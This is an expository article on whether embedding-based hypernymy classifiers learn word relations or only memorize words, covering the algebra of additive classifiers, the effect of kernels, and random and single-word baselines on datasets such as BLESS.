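# Lexical Memorization in Hypernymy Classifiers Trained on Word Embeddings

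## Hypernymy, word vectors and classifiers trained on word pairs

Hypernymy is the relation between a word and a broader word that covers it, as *animal* covers *dog*. In this pair, *animal* is the hypernym and *dog* is the hyponym. Taxonomies consist of such pairs, and programs that draw inferences from text need them, so computational linguists have long looked for ways to find them automatically. One way, which became popular after 2012, is to train a classifier on word embeddings. A word embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that summarizes the contexts in which a word occurs. The classifier takes the embeddings of two words and predicts whether the first word names a kind of the second.

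Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) argued in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* that the high early scores were misleading because the classifiers hardly related the two words to each other. Some of the success came from lexical memorization, in which a classifier learns that a particular word in one position predicts the label. For instance, it may learn that any pair with *animal* as its second word is probably a hypernym pair. Much of the rest came from recognizing words that look like category names, regardless of the other word.

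### Hypernymy and the relations around it

Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, give *cat*, *animal*, *puppy*, *tail* and *owner* as typical neighbours of *dog* in a vector space. *Animal* is a hypernym of *dog* and *puppy* is a hyponym. *Cat* is a co-hyponym, meaning that it shares a hypernym with *dog* but neither word is broader than the other. *Tail* names a part of a dog, a relation linguists call meronymy, and *owner* just appears in the same texts. A program cannot tell from closeness to *dog* which of the five is the hypernym. If anything, closeness favours co-hyponyms. Weeds, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms*, computed the fifteen nearest neighbours of *cat* from Wikipedia text and got thirteen co-hyponyms and two hypernyms.

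The other difficulty is that hypernymy has a direction. If a cat ran across the road, then an animal did, but an animal that ran across the road need not have been a cat. To draw the first inference and avoid the reverse, a program must identify which word is broader. Most similarity measures are symmetric, so the 0.29 that Weeds and colleagues report for *cat* and *animal* is the same in either order. Kotlerman, Dagan and colleagues (2010) raised this objection in *Directional distributional similarity for lexical inference* and designed an asymmetric measure. Such measures are based on the idea that a broad word should occur in nearly all the contexts of a narrower one and in some others. For example, people write about animal rights but seldom about dog rights. Supervised classifiers replace the hand-designed measure with one learned from examples.

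Part of this research concerns a looser relation, lexical entailment, which holds when one word implies another. Every hyponym entails its hypernym, but *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment* (Turney and Mohammad, 2014) also counts *glass* as entailing *fragile* and *bequeath* as entailing *heir*. Levy and colleagues used five datasets, three of which label entailment in this looser sense.

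### From contexts to vectors

Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The simplest way to build them is to count how often each word in a large body of text appears near every other word, say within two or five words on either side. A context can also include the neighbour's position ("*the*, immediately before") or a grammatical link ("subject of *bark*"). The counts form a table with one row per word and one column per context.

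Raw counts overstate the importance of words like *the*, which occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c)) ]

Suppose a text yields a million word-context pairs. The word *dog* appears in 1,000 of them, the context *bark* in 500, and both in 50. We would expect 0.5 such pairs by chance. The observed count is 100 times that, so the PMI is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. Positive PMI (PPMI) replaces negative values with zero.

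The rows of such a table are very long. Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012), in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, started from a table with 48,000 rows and 27,000 columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) shortens the rows by approximating the table M as a product of two much narrower tables, M ≈ WCᵀ, where W holds a short vector for each word and C a short vector for each context. Baroni and colleagues kept 300 dimensions, a common choice.

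Skip-gram learns short vectors without first building a table of co-occurrence counts. It starts with random vectors for all words and contexts and adjusts them as it goes through the text. Each adjustment raises the dot product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) of a word and a context that occur together, and lowers it for the same word and a few contexts drawn at random. Levy and colleagues tested PPMI, SVD and skip-gram vectors, each with three kinds of context, so their findings do not depend on a single way of building vectors.

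With any of these methods, each vector describes a single word, so information about how *dog* relates to *animal* has to come from comparing the two words' vectors.

### Training and scoring a classifier

The classifier is trained on labelled word pairs (x, y), where x is the candidate hyponym and y the candidate hypernym. For example, (dog, animal) is labelled positive and (dog, cat) negative. The researcher looks up the two words' vectors and combines them into one input. Concat joins them end to end, so ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ and ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ become ⟨1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6⟩. Diff subtracts x from y, giving ⟨3, 3, 3⟩. Diff is more compact but loses information. Weeds and colleagues note that a zero in the difference may mean that a context is equally typical of both words or that it occurs with neither.

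A linear classifier then multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results and accepts the pair if the total passes a threshold. Training finds weights that reproduce the labels. The usual versions, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), differ in how they choose the weights. An SVM can also use a kernel, a function that measures how similar a new pair is to the training pairs. A polynomial or bell-shaped kernel allows the boundary between accepted and rejected pairs to curve. The choice between a linear and a curved boundary matters because a linear score over concat is one sum for x plus another for y, with no term that depends on both.

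Finally, the classifier labels pairs that were not in its training set. A random split assigns each pair to the training or test set at random, so a word such as *animal* may occur in both. In a lexical split, the two sets share no words.

A classifier might be tested on 100 word pairs, 20 of which are true hypernym pairs, and label 25 as hypernym pairs, 15 of them correctly.

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: 15 correct acceptances and 70 correct rejections make 0.85.
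- Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), here 0.67.

A classifier that rejected every pair would have an accuracy of 0.80 on this test. Weeds and colleagues therefore built their datasets with equal numbers of positives and negatives, so that guessing yields 50% and accuracy becomes informative. F1 can also mislead, because a classifier that accepts every pair in a balanced set has perfect recall and an F1 of 0.67.

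### The five datasets

The counts below are those of Levy and colleagues, and the last column follows from them by arithmetic.

| Dataset | Positive label means | Pairs | Positives | Share | F1 from accepting every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS (2011) | hypernymy | 14,547 | 1,337 | 9.2% | .168 |
| Baroni 2012 (ENTAILMENT, LEDS) | hypernymy | 2,770 | 1,385 | 50.0% | .667 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | entailment | 2,940 | 880 | 29.9% | .461 |
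| Turney 2014 | entailment | 1,692 | 920 | 54.4% | .704 |
| Levy 2014 | entailment | 12,602 | 945 | 7.5% | .140 |

An F1 of .65 would thus be a strong result on BLESS and a worthless one on Turney 2014.

Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, built BLESS around 200 concrete, mostly unambiguous nouns in 17 classes such as birds, fruit, vehicles and weapons. They gathered related words for each noun from several sources, including WordNet, a database of English whose nouns form an is-a hierarchy, and a collection of properties that 725 volunteers had listed for everyday things. They then added random words of similar frequency, keeping only those that crowd workers unanimously judged unrelated to the noun. The full set has 26,554 related and random words, including verbs and adjectives, but work on hypernymy uses only the nouns. Each of the 200 nouns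 has on average about 7 hypernyms, 17 co-hyponyms, 15 parts and 33 random nouns, so the positives, which are the hypernyms, are scarce. Many nouns also share hypernyms, as *alligator*, *coyote* and *robin* share *animal*, so a classifier could identify many of the positives by remembering a handful of category names.

The Baroni 2012 set has three names in the literature. Baroni and colleagues built it by following chains of hypernyms in WordNet, such as the one from *pope* through *spiritual leader* to *leader*. They dropped the twenty most general hypernyms, such as *entity* and *object*, and had 1,385 pairs left after a manual check. They made the negatives by reversing 33% of the positives, as in (leader, pope), and shuffling words across the positives for the rest. Later descriptions often mention only the shuffling. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016), for example,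 describes the set as containing only hypernymy and random pairs. The omission matters a little, since the reversed pairs are the ones that test whether a classifier gets the direction right. Because of the shuffling, the same words appear in true and false pairs, so memorizing a word helps less than it does on BLESS. Hypernyms also recur less often than in BLESS, and Roller and colleagues counted 1,016 different ones in the set.

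The other three sets are broader. Kotlerman 2010 consists of noun pairs that occur in similar contexts, labeled by human annotators. The annotators counted one word as entailing another if it could replace the other in some natural sentence and the new sentence implied the original. Turney and Mohammad informally inspected the pairs and found many part-whole pairs as well as hypernymy.

The Turney 2014 dataset comes from a crowdsourced collection of examples for 79 semantic relations. Turney and Mohammad labeled each relation as entailing or not, and each pair has the label of its relation. According to Levy and colleagues, 77% of the positive pairs are not hypernyms, and the second word is often a quality or component of the first, as in *coat* and *warmth* or *chair* and *legs*. Papers report different sizes for the dataset; Roller and Erk give 2,188 pairs, of which 1,084 are positive.

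The Levy 2014 dataset comes from medical texts. Annotators had judged whether one short subject-verb-object statement entailed another. When two statements differed in only one noun, the pair of differing nouns received the same label as the statements. Levy and colleagues consider this the most realistic of the five datasets because people judged whole statements. It is also among the hardest, with few positive pairs and relations as loose as that between *hospital* and *doctor*.

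### What a high score could mean

Baroni and colleagues trained an SVM with a polynomial kernel on concat vectors and reached 88.6% accuracy on their noun pairs in ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. A threshold on cosine similarity reached 57.6%. A second SVM, trained only on phrases such as *big cat* paired with *cat*, still classified 69.3% of the noun pairs correctly. Baroni and colleagues concluded that the vectors encode entailment in a form that a classifier can detect. They also conjectured that the SVM succeeded because its kernel takes combinations of coordinates from the two words into account.

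Roller and colleagues trained a classifier on diff vectors and the squares of the differences, keeping test words out of training. They reported accuracies of .84 on BLESS and .85 on the Baroni set. The BLESS task was to choose among four relations, and always guessing the most common one gives .46. They thought the classifier had selected the dimensions on which a hyponym's contexts fall inside those of its hypernym. Weeds and colleagues reached an accuracy of .75 on balanced pairs from WordNet and concluded that two words' vectors are largely enough to predict whether a specific relation holds between them.

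Each of these conclusions takes the classifier to have learned a relation. A high score is compatible with at least two other explanations.

The classifier may have memorized particular words. After training on many positive pairs ending in *animal*, it accepts (rabbit, animal) without using any information in the vector for *rabbit*. Roller and colleagues suspected this when the accuracy of concat on BLESS rose from .76 to .98 after they let test words occur in training.

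The classifier may instead have learned to recognize category names in general. Weeds and colleagues raised the possibility that broad words could share features of context regardless of topic. A classifier that detects those features will recognize a prototypical hypernym, a word that resembles a category name regardless of the word it is paired with, even if the hypernym never occurred in training. It will then accept *vehicle* as a hypernym of both *bus* and *banana*.

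Only a classifier that has learned the relation itself should change its answer about *vehicle* when the other word changes. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Test pair | Memorized words | Look of a category name | Relation between the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| (rabbit, animal), with *animal* in many positive training pairs | accept | accept | accept |
| (cello, instrument), with neither word in training | no basis for an answer | accept | accept |
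| (banana, vehicle), with *vehicle* in many positive training pairs | accept | accept | reject |
| (animal, rabbit), with *rabbit* never a hypernym in training | reject | reject | reject |

A classifier can reject the reversed pair in the last row merely because *rabbit* does not resemble a category name, so rejecting it does not show that the classifier has learned the relation. Testing on new vocabulary distinguishes memorizing words from the other two explanations. Distinguishing between recognizing category names and recognizing the relation requires a mismatched pair such as (banana, vehicle), which joins the x of one true pair to the y of another. The Baroni set contains negatives made this way and BLESS does not, which is a reason to expect the same classifier to learn different things from the two.

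## Algebra: what a linear classifier on two word vectors can represent

A linear classifier over concat or diff cannot represent whether two words belong together. It scores a pair by adding a number for the first word to a number for the second, and neither number depends on the other word. This limit comes from the form of the classifier, so better vectors or more training data cannot remove it. The limit does not apply to the variant of diff that Roller and colleagues used. It also does not apply to classifiers with a polynomial kernel, although Levy and colleagues wrote that it does.

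### The score is a sum of two separate parts

If each word vector has d coordinates, a concat input has 2d coordinates and the classifier has 2d weights. Call the first d weights u and the other d weights v. The weights in u only ever multiply coordinates of x, and those in v only multiply coordinates of y, so

score(x, y) = u · x + v · y = a(x) + b(y),

and the classifier accepts the pair if the score exceeds a threshold t. Suppose x is ⟨1, 2, 3⟩, y is ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ and the six weights are ⟨1, 0, −1, 0, 2, 0⟩. Then a(x) is −2, b(y) is 10 and the score is 8. Putting another word in place of x changes the −2 and leaves the 10 as it was.

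The classifier's weight vector defines a hyperplane, the flat boundary between accepted and rejected inputs. Roller and Erk split this vector into a hypernym half and a hyponym half. They call the halves prototypicality vectors because each measures only how well one word fits its role as hypernym or hyponym. The score has no interaction term, such as the dot product x · y, which would be high when the two words have similar vectors.

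Roller and Erk add that diff has the same property, but they don't show the derivation. With weights w, the score is w · (y − x) = w · y − w · x, so a(x) is −w · x and b(y) is w · y. Diff is therefore concat with the restriction u = −v, and concat can represent every classifier that diff can.

Under diff, every word has a single score s = w · word, whichever slot it occupies, and the classifier accepts a pair (x, y) if s(y) exceeds s(x) by more than t. It therefore arranges the whole vocabulary on one line from specific to general. If t is zero or more, it can never accept both a pair and its reverse, and if it accepts (dog, mammal) and (mammal, animal), it must also accept (dog, animal). Hypernymy has both properties, but a diff classifier can reproduce them without any information about whether the two words are related.

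Levy and colleagues reached the same conclusion through kernels. An SVM can score a new pair by comparing it with certain training pairs, called support vectors. Each support pair (xs, ys) has a coefficient β, positive for a true pair and negative for a false one, and the score is the sum of β · K over all of them, where K is the kernel. For a linear SVM, Levy and colleagues worked out K as follows:

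- concat: K = x · xs + y · ys
- diff: K = x · xs + y · ys − x · ys − y · xs

The word vectors all have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. Under concat, the similarity between a new pair and a training pair is the similarity of their first words plus the similarity of their second words. Diff also subtracts the similarity between each word of the new pair and the word in the opposite slot of the training pair. Every dot product compares a word of the new pair with a word of the training pair, so the new pair's own words, x and y, are never compared with each other. Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifier cannot detect whether x and y are related at all.

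Summing over the support pairs connects the two derivations, though neither paper writes out the sum. For concat, the sum is x · (Σ β xs) + y · (Σ β ys), which is the additive form with u = Σ β xs and v = Σ β ys. So v is a weighted sum of the vectors of the second words in the training data, with positive weights for true pairs and negative weights for false pairs.

The same problem arises in classifiers that take a text and an image. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, give the same decomposition for these classifiers. They call a model additive if its score is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, and interactive if it is not.

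### Why accepting two true pairs forces an error

The additive form has a consequence that can be proved in a few lines of arithmetic. Neither Levy and colleagues nor Roller and Erk give this proof, but it uses only the form they derive.

Suppose a classifier accepts both (banana, fruit) and (car, vehicle). Then a(banana) + b(fruit) > t and a(car) + b(vehicle) > t. Adding the two gives

a(banana) + b(fruit) + a(car) + b(vehicle) > 2t.

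The same four numbers, in a different order, are the scores of the two mismatched pairs:

[a(banana) + b(vehicle)] + [a(car) + b(fruit)] > 2t.

If two numbers add up to more than 2t, at least one of them is greater than t, so the classifier must accept (banana, vehicle), (car, fruit), or both.

For example, let a(banana) = 0.2, a(car) = 0.4, b(fruit) = 0.9, b(vehicle) = 0.7 and t = 1.0.

| Pair | Score | Decision | Correct? |
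|---|---|---|---|
| (banana, fruit) | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | accept | yes |
| (car, vehicle) | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | accept | yes |
| (banana, vehicle) | 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 | reject | yes |
| (car, fruit) | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | accept | no |

The scores of the two true pairs add up to 2.2, and so do the scores of the two mismatched pairs. Changing the threshold does not help, since at 1.2 the classifier rejects both true pairs and still accepts (car, fruit), which has the highest score of the four. Different values of a and b could move the error to (banana, vehicle) but not remove it.

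The example also shows that an additive classifier ranks candidate hypernyms in the same order for every word. *Fruit* scores 0.2 higher than *vehicle* whether the first word is *banana* or *car*. The first word only determines how many candidates, starting from the top of the ranking, the classifier accepts.

Hessel and Lee's more general count covers this case. With one yes-or-no feature on each side, there are four possible inputs and sixteen ways to label them. Additive models can fit fourteen. The exceptions are XOR, true when the two features differ, and XNOR, true when they match. If the features record whether each word concerns food or transport, the correct labels for the four pairs above follow XNOR. With three features on each side, they sampled over five million random logical functions and found none that an additive model fitted perfectly.

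The four-pair proof extends to larger sets. Suppose there are n true pairs in which no word occurs twice and every mismatch is false. Any two true pairs yield two mismatches, and a classifier that accepts both true pairs must accept at least one of the mismatches. So a classifier that accepts all n true pairs must accept at least half of all mismatches. If its recall is r, the minimum share is about r²/2 for large n, so a classifier with a recall of 0.8 has a match error (the share of mismatches it accepts) of at least about 0.32.

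A classifier could in principle reach this minimum. If the pairs are numbered from 1 to n, with a = −i and b = i for the words of pair i and the threshold just below zero, the classifier accepts every true pair and exactly half of the mismatches. Levy and colleagues measured match errors nearly as high as recall, well above the minimum, so the additive form cannot fully explain their result, which also depends on which weights training found.

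Suppose the negatives in a training set are a complete shuffle of the positives, so that each word occurs in the same slot equally often in true and false pairs. An additive classifier then gives the true pairs and the false pairs the same average score, whatever its weights. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its best solution is to set all the weights to zero. At zero, the positives and negatives have opposite effects on each weight's gradient, which cancel, and because the training loss is convex, no other weights can do better. The Baroni 2012 set is partly of this kind, but a third of its negatives are reversed pairs, which an additive classifier can learn to reject.

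### What the proof does not establish

The proof limits what the weights can express. It does not show that the classifier memorizes particular words.

If each vector had one coordinate per vocabulary word, v would contain a separate number for each word, and the classifier could only memorize. But similar words have nearby embeddings, and b(device) and b(appliance) can differ by at most the length of v times the distance between the two words' vectors. A classifier that has learned to give *device* a high number may therefore do the same for *appliance* without having seen it. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) uses these two words, one from the BLESS training set and one from the test set, to suggest that classifiers may learn regions of the vector space where category names lie rather than the names themselves. Roller and Erk accept that the additive form limits performance but consider the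 account incomplete, since it does not explain why concat remains such a strong baseline.

The proof leaves open whether the vectors contain information about the relation, because a linear classifier can fail even when they do. Hessel and Lee drew pairs of random 100-dimensional vectors, dropped those whose dot product was close to zero, and labelled each remaining pair by whether its dot product was positive or negative. They then projected the vectors into 2,000 and 1,000 dimensions to make the task harder. A linear classifier over the joined vectors got 52.8% of the test pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. An SVM with a polynomial kernel got 99.6% and a small neural network got 99.0%, so the inputs did contain the information needed to determine the label. Levy and colleagues suspected that vectors built from the contexts of single words might not contain the relational information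 at all. They may be right, but a linear classifier's failure is not evidence for it.

The result also applies only to linear classifiers. *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (2016) describes Levy and colleagues' claim as one about linear classifiers, although they made a broader claim. The paper also tests a network with a hidden layer to see whether non-linearity makes a difference.

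### Quadratic kernels do contain an interaction

The restriction to linear classifiers matters for reading the early work. Both Baroni and colleagues and Roller and colleagues gave concat vectors to SVMs with a polynomial kernel of degree 3, and Levy and colleagues tried quadratic kernels alongside linear ones. In their analysis, Levy and colleagues wrote that polynomial kernels also lack x · y and so have the same flaw. They did not show the expansion, which for a quadratic kernel over concat is

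(x · xs + y · ys)² = (x · xs)² + (y · ys)² + 2(x · xs)(y · ys).

It is true that x · y does not appear on the right-hand side. However, the last term depends on x and y jointly. It is large only when x resembles the first word of the training pair *and* y resembles the second. Adding it up over all the support pairs gives

Σ 2β (x · xs)(y · ys) = xᵀMy, where M = Σ 2β xs ysᵀ.

Here xs ysᵀ is the table of all products of a coordinate of xs with a coordinate of ys, and M is a weighted sum of such tables. The term xᵀMy is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of x and y when the other is fixed. If M is a multiple of the identity matrix, the term is a multiple of x · y, the quantity that Levy and colleagues said was missing.

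As a toy example, let *banana* and *fruit* both have the vector ⟨1, 0⟩, and let *car* and *vehicle* both have ⟨0, 1⟩. The support pairs are (banana, fruit) and (car, vehicle), each with β = 1. In each sum below, the first number comes from comparing the test pair with (banana, fruit) and the second from comparing it with (car, vehicle).

| Test pair | Linear kernel | Quadratic kernel |
|---|---|---|
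| (banana, fruit) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| (car, vehicle) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| (banana, vehicle) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (car, fruit) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The linear kernel gives all four pairs the same score. With the quadratic kernel, a threshold of 3 separates the true pairs from the mismatched ones. Here M is twice the identity matrix, so the interaction term is 2(x · y). The claim about polynomial kernels is therefore wrong about what such a classifier can represent.

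The cubic kernel used by Baroni and colleagues also includes interactions between the two words, as they noted at the time. It multiplies coordinates in threes, and many of these products combine coordinates from both word vectors, so the four-pair proof does not apply to their classifier.

A classifier that can represent an interaction may not learn a useful one in training. Levy and colleagues included the quadratic SVMs when they compared match error with recall, and match error stayed close to recall across all their configurations. The algebra cannot explain this result for the quadratic classifiers, so the training data is a likelier reason. BLESS has no negatives built like (banana, vehicle), so a classifier can get most of the labels right from y alone and gains little from learning anything more.

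Hessel and Lee found the same thing on a larger scale, using a method they devised to remove the interactions from any trained classifier. The method scores every pairing of a first input with a second input, then replaces each score with the average for its first input, plus the average for its second input, minus the overall average. In the toy example all of these averages are 3, so each of the four quadratic scores becomes 3 and the classifier can no longer tell the pairs apart. An additive classifier's scores do not change. Hessel and Lee applied the method to the best interactive model on each of seven image-and-text tasks. On six of them, removing the interactions essentially did not hurt performance, even where the interactive model had beaten a linear one. A curved decision boundary can evidently help by describing each input better on its own, so when a non-linear classifier scores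 higher than a linear one on word pairs, the gain need not come from relating the words.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, build the interaction into their classifier of word pairs. They score each relation as xᵀWy, where x and y are the two words' vectors in a language model and each relation has its own matrix W. For a fixed x, the weights on y are Wᵀx. The boundary between accepted and rejected second words therefore rotates as x changes, so the classifier can rank *fruit* above *vehicle* for *banana* and below it for *car*. In an additive classifier, changing x only shifts the boundary, without rotating it.

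### Squared differences can express cosine similarity

Levy and colleagues cite Roller and colleagues as an example of diff, but their equation for diff leaves out the squared differences that this classifier also received. Roller and colleagues computed them from vectors scaled to length 1. They do not expand the square, but it contains a product of the two words:

(yᵢ − xᵢ)² = xᵢ² + yᵢ² − 2xᵢyᵢ.

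Summed over all coordinates, the squares of x add up to 1 and so do the squares of y, which leaves 2 − 2(x · y), or 2 − 2cos(x, y). A linear classifier that puts a weight of −½ on every squared difference thus computes cos(x, y) − 1. With the plain differences added, its score is

w · (y − x) + cos(x, y) − 1.

The first part can represent which word is broader, and the second can represent whether the words are similar. The classifier is linear in its features but not additive in x and y, so the four-pair proof does not apply to it. If the weights on the squares differ, some coordinates count more than others in the comparison. The classifier is still less flexible than a quadratic kernel, because it multiplies each coordinate of x only by the same coordinate of y.

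The results fit this analysis. Roller and colleagues observed that the squared features mostly received negative weights and helped separate random pairs from the rest, as a similarity term would. Removing these features lowered accuracy on BLESS from .84 to .80. Roller and Erk later found that adding the squares to diff raised F1 from .805 to .865 on the Baroni set and from .440 to .510 on BLESS.

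Vu and Shwartz (2018), in *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment*, tested adding squared differences or the plain products xᵢyᵢ to the usual inputs. One of their four datasets, ROOT09, includes negatives made by switching words between hyponym-hypernym pairs, so by the four-pair proof, additive classifiers should do poorly there and products should help most. On a random split of ROOT09, the best linear classifier without such features had an F1 of 65.9, slightly below the 68.5 of a linear classifier given only y. Adding products raised the first score to 84.6. On the other three datasets, the best gain from adding products or squared differences was between 0.1 and 5.7 points.

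A cosine term still has the usual bias towards co-hyponyms. Vu and Shwartz report a mean cosine in BLESS of .141 for random pairs, .279 for hypernym pairs and .426 for co-hyponyms. The term can therefore help reject (banana, vehicle), but the classifier needs its other features to rank (banana, fruit) above (banana, apple).

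## Baselines that see one word, or vectors without meaning

The additive form limits what a linear classifier can represent, but it does not show what information a trained classifier relies on. Training classifiers without some of that information gives some evidence. Weeds and colleagues trained classifiers on random numbers in place of word vectors, and on the second word alone. Levy and colleagues later kept only the identity of the second word. If the score barely drops, a classifier can do well on that dataset without the missing information, although the full classifier may still use it.

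### Random vectors in place of real ones

Weeds and colleagues began with a balanced set of 1,976 noun pairs from BLESS. For each of the 200 BLESS nouns, they took 80% of the hypernyms as positives. For the negatives, they reversed the remaining hypernym pairs and added equal numbers of co-hyponyms, parts and random nouns. *Animal* is therefore the second word of many positive pairs and of few or no negative ones.

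Linear SVMs classified more than 95% of these pairs correctly in five-fold cross-validation. Weeds and colleagues then gave each noun a vector of 1,000 random numbers, whereas the real vectors had an average of 398 non-zero features. The results did not differ significantly from those with real vectors.

A random vector contains no information about a word's meaning, but it still identifies the word because the word has the same vector in every pair. In 1,000 dimensions, up to 1,000 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A linear classifier can therefore assign any score to each of those words, such as a high one for *animal* and a low one for *wing*.

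A classifier trained on the difference between two words' vectors (diff) can make a simple inference even when the vectors only identify the words and carry no information about their meaning. Weeds and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on (cat, mammal) and (mammal, animal) could get (cat, animal) right from those two pairs alone. A diff classifier can do this because it places all words on one scale from specific to general.

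To prevent this, they removed every training pair that shared a word with the test pairs. Random vectors then did no better than 52%, while real vectors reached 75%, so the real ones contain information that carries over to new words. The drop from over 95% to 75% is harder to interpret, because removing shared words not only stopped the classifier from recognizing words it had seen in training but also took away much of the relevant training data. If *robin* is in the test set, the training set loses every pair containing *robin* or any word paired with it in the test set. In a collection as small as BLESS, that removes practically everything about the domain, as Weeds and colleagues noted when discussing co-hyponyms.

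A classifier can also identify individual words from a few ordinary measurements. In *Nine Features in a Random Forest to Learn Taxonomical Semantic Relations*, Santus, Lenci and colleagues (2016) used nine numbers per pair, eight of which describe a single word, such as its frequency. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached an F1 of 94.6 on nearly all of the BLESS pairs, while logistic regression and an SVM both reached 65.5. On WordNet pairs in which words hardly recur, the three methods scored between 67.7 and 69.8. Santus and colleagues suspected that the forest was better at learning facts about the taxonomy from the training pairs, even with few features. This is plausible because a decision tree can isolate a frequency range so narrow that it contains only *animal*.

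Their own random baseline seems to suggest the opposite. A random forest given thirteen random numbers per pair scored an F1 of 33.4 on a three-way task, which is chance level. They thought thirteen features might be too few, but nine had apparently been enough for memorization. If they drew new numbers for each pair instead of fixing them for each word, the forest could not have learned to recognize individual words, which would explain the result better.

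### A dataset that uses each word once per slot

Filtering BLESS left little training data, so Weeds and colleagues built a second dataset in which memorizing a word would not help a classifier. They listed 7,613 WordNet nouns that were not rare and had one dominant sense, and looked for pairs in which the second noun is an ancestor of the first. They kept two thirds of these pairs as positives and reversed the rest to make negatives, then added co-hyponym pairs. Of the resulting 2,564 pairs, half are positive, a quarter are reversed and a quarter are co-hyponyms.

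No word may occur twice in the same slot. If the set contains (cat, animal), it can't contain (dog, animal), although *animal* may still occur once as a first word. A classifier that learns a high score for *animal* in the second slot therefore can't apply it to any test pair. By contrast, the BLESS test set in *Hypernyms under Siege* has 1,185 hypernym pairs but only 129 different second words, or about nine pairs for each.

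Random vectors again did no better than 52% on the WordNet set, while real vectors reached 75% with diff and 74% with concat. *Hypernyms under Siege* reports a similar result for concat using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks true pairs above false ones. Average precision among the hundred top-ranked pairs was .873 on the WordNet data and at least .995 on BLESS. According to the paper, the WordNet score, which is lower but still well above chance, suggests that classifiers can abstract away from particular words. However, because few words are as general as *animal*, the rule against repetition also forces the WordNet set to include more specific second words, as in (quirk, strangeness).

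### Hiding the first word

Weeds and colleagues' other baseline was a linear SVM given only the second word's vector. They also tried two rules based on the number of different contexts in which a word occurs. One rule accepts a pair if the second word's count exceeds a threshold, and the other accepts it if that count exceeds the first word's. The accuracies below are for the BLESS set without shared words and for the WordNet set.

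| Method | BLESS | WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, second word only | .75 | .69 |
| SVM, diff | .74 | .75 |
| SVM, concat | .68 | .74 |
| Second word has many contexts | .58 | .65 |
| Second word has more contexts than the first | .56 | .70 |
| Most frequent training label | .54 | .50 |

The standard errors are below .02, so the difference between .75 and .74 on BLESS is not meaningful. A classifier given only the second word did as well on BLESS as any other. Weeds and colleagues concluded that the best approach on this dataset is to learn what general terms look like, without comparing the two words.

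On the WordNet set, an SVM that sees only the second word still scores .69. Memorizing words cannot explain this, because each word occurs only once in each position and the SVM fails when trained on random vectors. It must have learned features that broad words share. Much of what it learned may be quite crude, since counting the second word's contexts gives .65.

Diff beats the second word alone by six points on WordNet. Because diff is additive, the gain has to come from what the first word's vector indicates on its own, not from the relation between the words. The set's composition makes such a gain possible. Suppose a classifier orders all nouns correctly from specific to general and accepts a pair whenever the second noun is more general. It would get every positive and every reversed pair right, and about half of the co-hyponyms by guessing. Its accuracy would be .50 + .25 + .125 =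 .875, well above diff's .75, even though it cannot tell whether two nouns are related.

Santus and colleagues measured F1 for the same SVMs on the pairs that their word counts covered. On BLESS, the second word alone scored 97.8, concat 96.7 and diff 86.5. These scores come from five-fold cross-validation and are close to those Weeds and colleagues found before removing shared words, so the training and test sets presumably shared words. On WordNet, the second word alone scored 66.3, and concat and diff both scored 74.1. How much the first word adds thus depends on the dataset, whether one measures accuracy or F1.

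### Reducing the second word to its identity

Levy and colleagues measured memorization more directly. They represented y by a one-hot vector, which has one coordinate per vocabulary word, with a 1 for y and 0 everywhere else. A linear classifier over such vectors can only memorize which second words tended to occur in true pairs. They then added contextual features to the one-hot vectors and trained again. Both times they split the pairs randomly into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing.

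Levy and colleagues give no baseline for these F1 values. The "Always yes" column repeats the F1 from accepting every pair, which is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of positive pairs. These values are calculated from the full datasets, and p may differ somewhat in the test portions.

| Dataset | Always yes | Identity of y | Identity plus contexts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | .168 | .960 | .960 | .000 |
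| Levy 2014 | .140 | .302 | .370 | .068 |
| Kotlerman 2010 | .461 | .346 | .437 | .091 |
| Turney 2014 | .704 | .644 | .747 | .103 |
| Baroni 2012 | .667 | .638 | .802 | .164 |

Levy and colleagues point out that contextual features add less than ten points on the larger datasets, and conclude that memorization accounts for much of the classifiers' success. The BLESS results support this conclusion. Accepting every pair gives an F1 of .168, word identities alone raise it to .960, and contextual features add nothing. On Levy 2014, word identities also do better than accepting every pair, but their F1 is only .302, so there is little success to explain.

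The other three datasets do not support the conclusion, because on each of them the classifier that memorizes words scores below a baseline that accepts every pair. On Kotlerman 2010, the full classifier gains only nine points over the memorizing one and still falls below the baseline, so there is no visible success for memorization to explain. On Baroni 2012, the contextual features lift the classifier above the baseline, as expected given the dataset's shuffled negatives.

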